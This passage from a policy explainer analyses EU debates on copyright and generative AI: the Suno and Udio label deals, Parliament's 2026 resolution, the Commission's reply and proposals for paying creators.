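The drafters evidently listened to rightsholders on some points, and the writers' council welcomed the replacement of "reasonable" and "best efforts" with firmer commitments. But on ready-made datasets, the final code gives the groups less than the draft they had attacked. In January they had warned that providers could escape responsibility by relying on "flimsy warranties" from suppliers, and the final code does not require even those warranties. This matters for cases like Books3, which AI developers downloaded as a finished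 dataset without needing to crawl.

### The Suno and Udio answer

In late 2025 Suno and Udio, services that generate songs from written prompts, settled legal disputes with major record labels and signed licensing deals with them. Performers were angry because the labels had not asked them. The group AEPO-ARTIS complained in *MEPs question the legality of major label AI deals* that some labels had also taken shares in AI companies, with no guarantee that artists would receive any of the profits. A few months earlier, AEPO-ARTIS and the labels' federation, IFPI, had signed the same statement against the code and the template.

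French musicians had a particularly strong complaint because their collective management organisations had opted out on their behalf, for both the songs and the recordings. According to Szczepanski (2026), in *Opt-out and generative AI*, seven members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from four political groups put a written question to the Commission on 18 December 2025. One of them was Emma Rafowicz, who had questioned Virkkunen at her hearing. The MEPs asked Virkkunen to confirm that companies offering services like Suno and Udio in the EU must always respect the French opt-out. They also asked whether such companies must get explicit authorisation from the French organisations before using their repertoire.

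Virkkunen replied on 20 February 2026. AEPO-ARTIS quotes her as writing that if collective management organisations have opted out in line with Article 4(3), mining "would henceforth require prior authorisation from the concerned rightsholders", including for AI training. She added that "this obligation applies regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the relevant copying takes place.

Virkkunen accepted that an organisation can opt out on behalf of its members, which is useful to performers. AEPO-ARTIS went much further. It claimed in its headline that models trained without respecting opt-outs "cannot be deployed within the EU", but the quoted passages do not support this. It also saw "undeniably clear" proof that EU copyright rules have international effect.

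Virkkunen described a duty, not the penalty for breaching it. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it if it refuses, but that would follow an investigation. Ignoring an opt-out does not automatically get a developer's model banned.

The claim about international effect depends on what "this obligation" means. Her sentence closely follows recital 106 of the AI Act, where the obligation is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In the letter to the French National Assembly, which she had signed four months earlier, she stated more clearly that the AI Act's two copyright provisions apply to every GPAI model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. She did not say that the Copyright Directive itself applies to copying abroad. SCL's *European Parliament Committee says protect copyrighted work used by generative AI* (2026) reported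 that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee wanted EU copyright law to apply regardless of where training happens. AEPO-ARTIS read Virkkunen's answer as endorsing that position, but if "this obligation" means only the policy requirement, she was restating existing law.

Suppose the violinist belongs to a French organisation that has opted out, and a company copies her recording in the United States to train a model that it then offers in France. If the AI Act covers the model, the AI Office can ask whether the company's copyright policy deals with her opt-out. But a French court would not necessarily treat the American copying as an infringement of EU copyright law.

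Virkkunen also did not give the MEPs the confirmation they wanted about Suno and Udio. She made the need for permission conditional on a valid opt-out, and in the quoted passages she does not confirm that the French opt-outs are valid. She also referred to authorisation from "the concerned rightsholders", whereas the MEPs had asked about the collective management organisations. If a performer's contract transferred the relevant rights to the label, the label may be the one entitled to give permission. AEPO-ARTIS insists that Universal Music, one of the major labels, does not hold those rights. The dispute over the deals is mainly about who holds them, which probably depends on individual contracts and national law.

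The AI Act's copyright duties cover general-purpose models, and a model that only makes music may not qualify as one. If it does not, the performers would have to rely on copyright law alone.

### The opposite criticism

Economists at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, see the copyright duties themselves as the problem. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) argues that more training data makes models better, while opt-outs reduce the supply of data and licences raise its price. Negotiating with millions of rightsholders would also be expensive, and for many small websites the cost of a deal could exceed the fee. Collective licensing would not help much in Bruegel's view, because someone would still have to track and value each work's use.

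Bruegel therefore partly approves of the feature of the template that creators most dislike, its list of only the top domains. The list leaves out the small publishers with whom a deal is least likely to be worth the trouble, though Bruegel warns that the resulting models may serve smaller languages and cultures badly. Bruegel also largely agrees with creators about the effect of the code, calling the code a "subtle weakening of copyright enforcement", but it thinks weaker enforcement is what persuaded most major AI companies to sign.

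Bruegel is most sceptical about the idea, which Virkkunen has endorsed, that the AI Act's copyright duties apply to a model wherever its developer trained it. Developers train few leading models in the EU, and Bruegel doubts that they would retrain the others on data acceptable in Europe. It argues that if US courts accept AI training as fair use, the EU will have to align its rules with America's or risk losing access to the best models. It would prefer the EU to widen the text and data mining exception and regulate models' outputs instead of their training data.

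The argument about small websites is convincing for individual deals, but weaker for large publishers, record labels and picture agencies, which already license their catalogues and can negotiate for many works at once. Bruegel's warning about losing access to models has not come true so far. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in the EU after enforcement began. But the AI Office has not yet fined anyone over an incomplete summary, so companies have not had to choose between full compliance and leaving the European market.

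## What has Parliament asked for on payment to creators, and has Virkkunen's position changed?

At her hearing in 2024, Virkkunen told Parliament that 2026 would be the time to consider improving the Copyright Directive, including on fair remuneration. Parliament set out its own wishes in a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which MEPs adopted on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, led the work on the text as rapporteur. The resolution does not bind the Commission. Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, and it can reply to a resolution of this kind without proposing anything.

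MEPs called current copyright law "insufficient" for licensing works to generative AI companies and asked for an additional legal framework. Later in the same resolution, they asked the Commission to assess the existing rules urgently, "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". The wording probably reflects a compromise between political groups. It lets the Commission claim to be following the resolution while it is still deciding whether to legislate.

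### Lists of works, and what happens without them

Parliament wants providers to publish or hand over "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". This is far more than the Commission's template, which requires providers to list only the larger sources. Parliament would extend the duty to material that a model retrieves while answering a question, and to companies that only use AI systems. It also rejects the argument that such information is a trade secret.

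However, the itemised list appears only in the recitals. In the numbered demands, MEPs asked more generally for "transparency and source documentation", recommended improving the template, and accepted that trade secrets need some protection.

Parliament also wants the law to presume that a company used a work if the company has not met these transparency duties in full. For the photographer from the earlier example, this would work as follows:

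1. She sues a provider that has not supplied a complete list.
2. The court assumes that the provider trained on her pictures, so she does not have to prove it.
3. The provider can rebut this by showing that her pictures were not in its data.
4. If it cannot, and she wins the case, it also pays her reasonable legal costs.

This would remove the main obstacle that people with small websites face in bringing a lawsuit, but the photographer could still lose. If she never opted out, and the text and data mining exception covers generative AI, the provider could argue that it was allowed to copy her pictures.

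The list would be hard to compile. A provider should be able to list the web addresses it copied from, but it often cannot tell who made a picture or whether copyright still protects it, and there is no complete register of protected works to check. To address this, Parliament proposes that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), receive the information and notify rightsholders. The EUIPO mainly registers trade marks and designs, and would need new powers and money to take on this role.

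### Licences, past use and the news media

Parliament prefers negotiated payment to a fixed tariff. It asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences sector by sector, so that music, books and journalism could each have their own terms. It wants these licences to be accessible to individual creators and small firms. Rightsholders would remain free to decide whether to license and at what price, and AI companies would have to respect a refusal.

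MEPs opposed a global licence that would let a provider train on everything for a flat rate. They argued that payment should reflect the value of the content and that the parties should negotiate it in good faith.

MEPs were less definite about past use, asking the Commission to "examine whether there is a possible solution" for immediate payment where providers have already used works and no licensing market yet exists. This may be hard to reconcile with the rejection of a flat rate, because a lump sum is the obvious way to pay for past training without records of which works a company used.

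Parliament proposed that the EUIPO manage a list of opt-outs in a few standard machine-readable formats. Earlier opt-outs would remain valid, and the office could refer to lists that others already keep.

News media would get the strongest protection. Press publishers, journalists and editors should have "full control" over training on their content, and other uses, such as chatbot answers based on today's articles, would need their express consent. Parliament also wants the Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets when the companies demonstrably divert the outlets' traffic and revenue. In a press release by the German authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht (2026), Tiemo Wölken, a Social Democrat who helped negotiate the text, said the survival of news media was at stake.

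Creative groups welcomed the resolution. The Deutscher Kulturrat, an umbrella body for German cultural organisations, later cited it to support its call for much stronger rights over AI uses.

CCIA, an association of technology companies, objected that the demands would amount to a "compliance tax". That term fits the itemised list, which would cost money to compile whether or not anyone got paid as a result. It fits licence fees less well, because they pay for material the companies use.

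The German technology association Bitkom argued more broadly in its *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026) that the core issue is whether an organisation that may lawfully read something may also analyse it at scale, and that cybersecurity, healthcare and research depend on the answer. This is a good reason not to abolish the text and data mining exception. But lawmakers could keep the exception for such uses and still require payment from companies whose models produce competing songs or articles.

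### What Virkkunen told the ministers

The Commission's first signals were cautious. In March 2026 a Commission official said that enforcing the existing rules might matter more than overhauling them.

Eight countries (Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain) then put the subject on the agenda of the culture ministers' meeting on 12 May. Their note, *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (Council of the EU, 2026), quoted the resolution at length but asked only for "a thorough assessment" and a discussion of possible proposals. Spain's minister, Ernest Urtasun, wanted more transparency and clarity on the scope of the text and data mining exception and the conditions for training. Croatia called for a "fast and targeted" revision. *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that France said little and that its culture minister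 did not attend.

Virkkunen answered for the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration*, she said she was "willing to consider new measures" for creators. She added that the Commission was looking closely at the data mining exception, the rules for online content-sharing platforms and the provisions on remuneration. By the last of these she probably meant the part of the Copyright Directive that entitles authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate pay when they license or transfer their rights. (The English article is a translation from French, so her exact words may have been slightly different.)

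GESAC, which represents authors' societies, welcomed what it called her acknowledgement "that additional targeted measures are needed". That goes further than the words Agence Europe quoted, which show only that she was willing to consider measures.

Her position had changed slightly. Before taking office, she had spoken only of investigating licensing mechanisms and discussing remuneration in 2026. By May 2026, the evaluation was under way and she was open to new measures, but she did not name any or say whether creators should have a right to payment or only a better chance of negotiating it. She does not seem to have gone further in public since then. Her August interview about the AI Office's first requests dealt with enforcement.

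### The Commission's reply, demand by demand

The European Commission also answered the resolution in writing in spring 2026, in the follow-up document that does not carry Virkkunen's name. It accepted several of Parliament's aims but none of its main instruments:

| Parliament's demand | Response | What the Commission wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Effective opt-outs | Accepts the aim | Opt-outs are "a crucial element" of the system; work on formats and a registry study continue |
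| Licences that pay rightsholders fairly | Accepts the aim, will explore the means | New measures might help the parties agree licences that respect a work's market value |
| A new legal framework | Will explore | The review may show a need for "adjustments" or additional measures |
| Itemised lists | Will explore something else | The template gives insight into training data; "complementary mechanisms" might add to it |
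| Control for news media | Will examine | The review will cover the press publishers' right and AI answers that replace articles |
| Presumption of use | No answer | It will investigate other ways to strengthen rightsholders' enforcement position |
| Payment for past use | No answer | Nothing |
| No global licence | No answer | Nothing |
| The EUIPO as manager of opt-outs | No answer | It discusses a registry without saying who would run it |
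| EU copyright law wherever training took place | No answer | It restates the AI Act's copyright-policy duty |

The Commission lists the paragraphs on past use and on the presumption in its headings, but does not mention either demand in the text below them. It does not list the paragraph on training outside the EU. This is weak evidence of its position, because the Commission may have wanted to avoid committing itself before finishing its review. Still, it had the opportunity to support or reject a presumption of use and payment for past training, the two demands that would probably cost AI companies the most.

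On the news media, the Commission also pointed to the Like Company case, which gave it a reason to wait for the Court.

### The review and the consultation

The Commission began collecting evidence for the review of the Copyright Directive the day after the ministers met. According to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), the Commission asked whether rightsholders have enough information about training data and whether AI licensing needs further help. *EU moves toward AI-copyright overhaul* (Preiss, 2026) described this as a step towards "targeted" legislation, which would also deal with deepfakes of performers and piracy of live events.

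*Creative industry, EU Commission clash over AI copyright review* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reported that in June, representatives of creative groups criticised the Commission for treating licensing deals as its preferred answer in the review. They pointed to territoriality and the lack of private enforcement. Both affect bargaining power, because a company that trained its model in the United States may believe it needs no European licence, and a publisher that cannot prove the company used its books has little leverage.

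The public consultation closed on 3 November 2026. Advocate General Szpunar published his Opinion in the Like Company case on the same day, so most respondents could not take it into account.

### Four ways to pay creators

The proposals now under discussion differ in when a company has to pay and in how much choice they leave to creators.

With an **individual licence**, one rightsholder and one AI company agree a price. This suits large publishers and record labels but does little for photographers, for whom a deal may not be worth the cost, or for novelists whose contracts give them no share of the publisher's fee.

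Under a voluntary **collective licence**, a collective management organisation negotiates for all its members and divides the money under its own rules. This reduces the cost of reaching many small rightsholders. For the press, Parliament suggested presuming that an organisation represents all rightsholders unless they choose to license individually. But a provider that believes the exception covers its training has no obvious reason to buy a voluntary licence.

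A **statutory remuneration right** is meant to solve that problem by making the company pay whether or not it wants a deal. Music on the radio already works in a similar way. The violinist cannot stop a station from playing her album, but EU law requires the station to pay, and the performers and the record label share the money, so she does not depend entirely on her contract with the label. However, this kind of right takes away her power to refuse unless the law combines the payment with an opt-out.

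Germany's state governments want a planned treaty on digital media to include a payment right of this kind for AI uses, according to heise's *Countries Want Royalties for AI*.

A **levy** is a charge on a product or a company's revenue that does not depend on which works the company used. Many EU countries already impose levies on devices that can copy music and films. With a levy on AI providers, creators would not have to prove that their works were used, but somebody would have to decide how to divide the money. For example, a 1% levy on a provider that earns EUR 1 billion in the EU would raise EUR 10 million, or EUR 20 each if 500,000 creators shared it equally. Paying more to creators whose works the provider used most would require records that are missing today.

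### Germany's proposal

The German government combines several of these ideas in its reply to the consultation. It has not published the reply, but the news agency dpa reported on it on 27 November. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that providers would pay when their systems generate text, music or video in the EU that competes with human works, but not for training as such.

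Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had outlined the idea on 9 November. She said that payment should not depend on whether a particular work is recognisable in the output. She reasoned that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the company trained the model. Under this approach, rightsholders would no longer have to prove that their work was in the training data, and companies could no longer avoid payment by training abroad.

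*EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) describes two ways of paying rightsholders. Those who allow unrestricted training would receive royalties through collecting societies, and those who opt out would negotiate individual licences. The money would go to rightsholders, so this would not be a tax in the ordinary sense, despite the article's title.

| Way of paying | Who pays | Who receives the money | Can creators refuse? |
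|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | A provider that wants the work | The rightsholder, who may owe the creator a share | Yes, if they hold the rights |
| Voluntary collective licence | A provider that wants the catalogue | The organisation's members | Yes, by staying out |
| Statutory remuneration right | Every provider that makes the use defined in the law | Those named in the law, usually through collective management organisations | Only if the law keeps an opt-out |
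| Levy | Every provider covered by the law | Creators or a fund, under a distribution rule | Not through the levy itself |
| German proposal | Providers whose systems generate competing content in the EU | Rightsholders, through collecting societies or individual deals | Yes, by opting out and negotiating |

Mills says the German proposal leaves two major questions open: how to calculate the fee and what counts as direct competition. A generated pop song clearly competes with other pop songs, but a chatbot's recipe might replace a cookbook for one reader and lead another to buy one.

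Under the second track, if a company trains abroad on the work of a novelist who has opted out and denies it, the novelist again has to prove it. The first track might satisfy Parliament's demand that creators can refuse, but if the collecting societies accept a flat rate for unrestricted training, it would look rather like the global licence that Parliament rejected.

### The member states' calls: 11, 15 or 13?

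The eight countries had asked for an assessment in May, but by November a larger group wanted legislation. Press reports give three figures for the size of the larger group, which appear to refer to two different texts.

- **Eleven countries:** on 17 November Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported that Germany and ten others were urging the Commission to propose new legislation. This was the German initiative for the culture ministers' meeting later that week.
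- **Fifteen countries:** by the meeting on 20 November Germany had 14 partners, including France, Poland and Spain. This appears to be the same initiative with four more supporters.
- **Thirteen countries:** on 3 December news agencies reported another call. Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) writes that 13 countries asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration when someone uses creators' works to develop AI. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) credits this initiative to Germany too.

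According to Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, the 15 countries behind the November text wanted appropriate payment, more transparency about training data and better enforcement, while AI companies would keep lawful access to protected content. Authors' societies called the text an "important signal" (Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*).

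The December call seems to be a separate and more specific text. That may explain why it has fewer backers, since it is easier to agree that creators deserve payment than to agree on a legal right to it. The call also refers to the use of works in developing AI, whereas Germany's own paper proposes charging for AI output, so even the leading country is considering more than one payment model.

Fifteen is the minimum number of countries needed for a qualified majority in the Council, where ministers vote on EU laws. Those countries must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population. But a country that asks for a proposal might not vote for the one the Commission writes.

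Parliament's culture committee added to the pressure on 1 December by adopting recommendations for the EU's planned AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors. The vote was 21 to none, with three abstentions. Schlinger (2026) reports in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* that members want the strategy to put human creativity first. The recommendations do not bind the Commission either.

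The Commission plans to present that strategy in the first quarter of 2027. It could also make a targeted legislative proposal on copyright at about the same time, but as of early December 2026 it had not committed to making one or announced a date.
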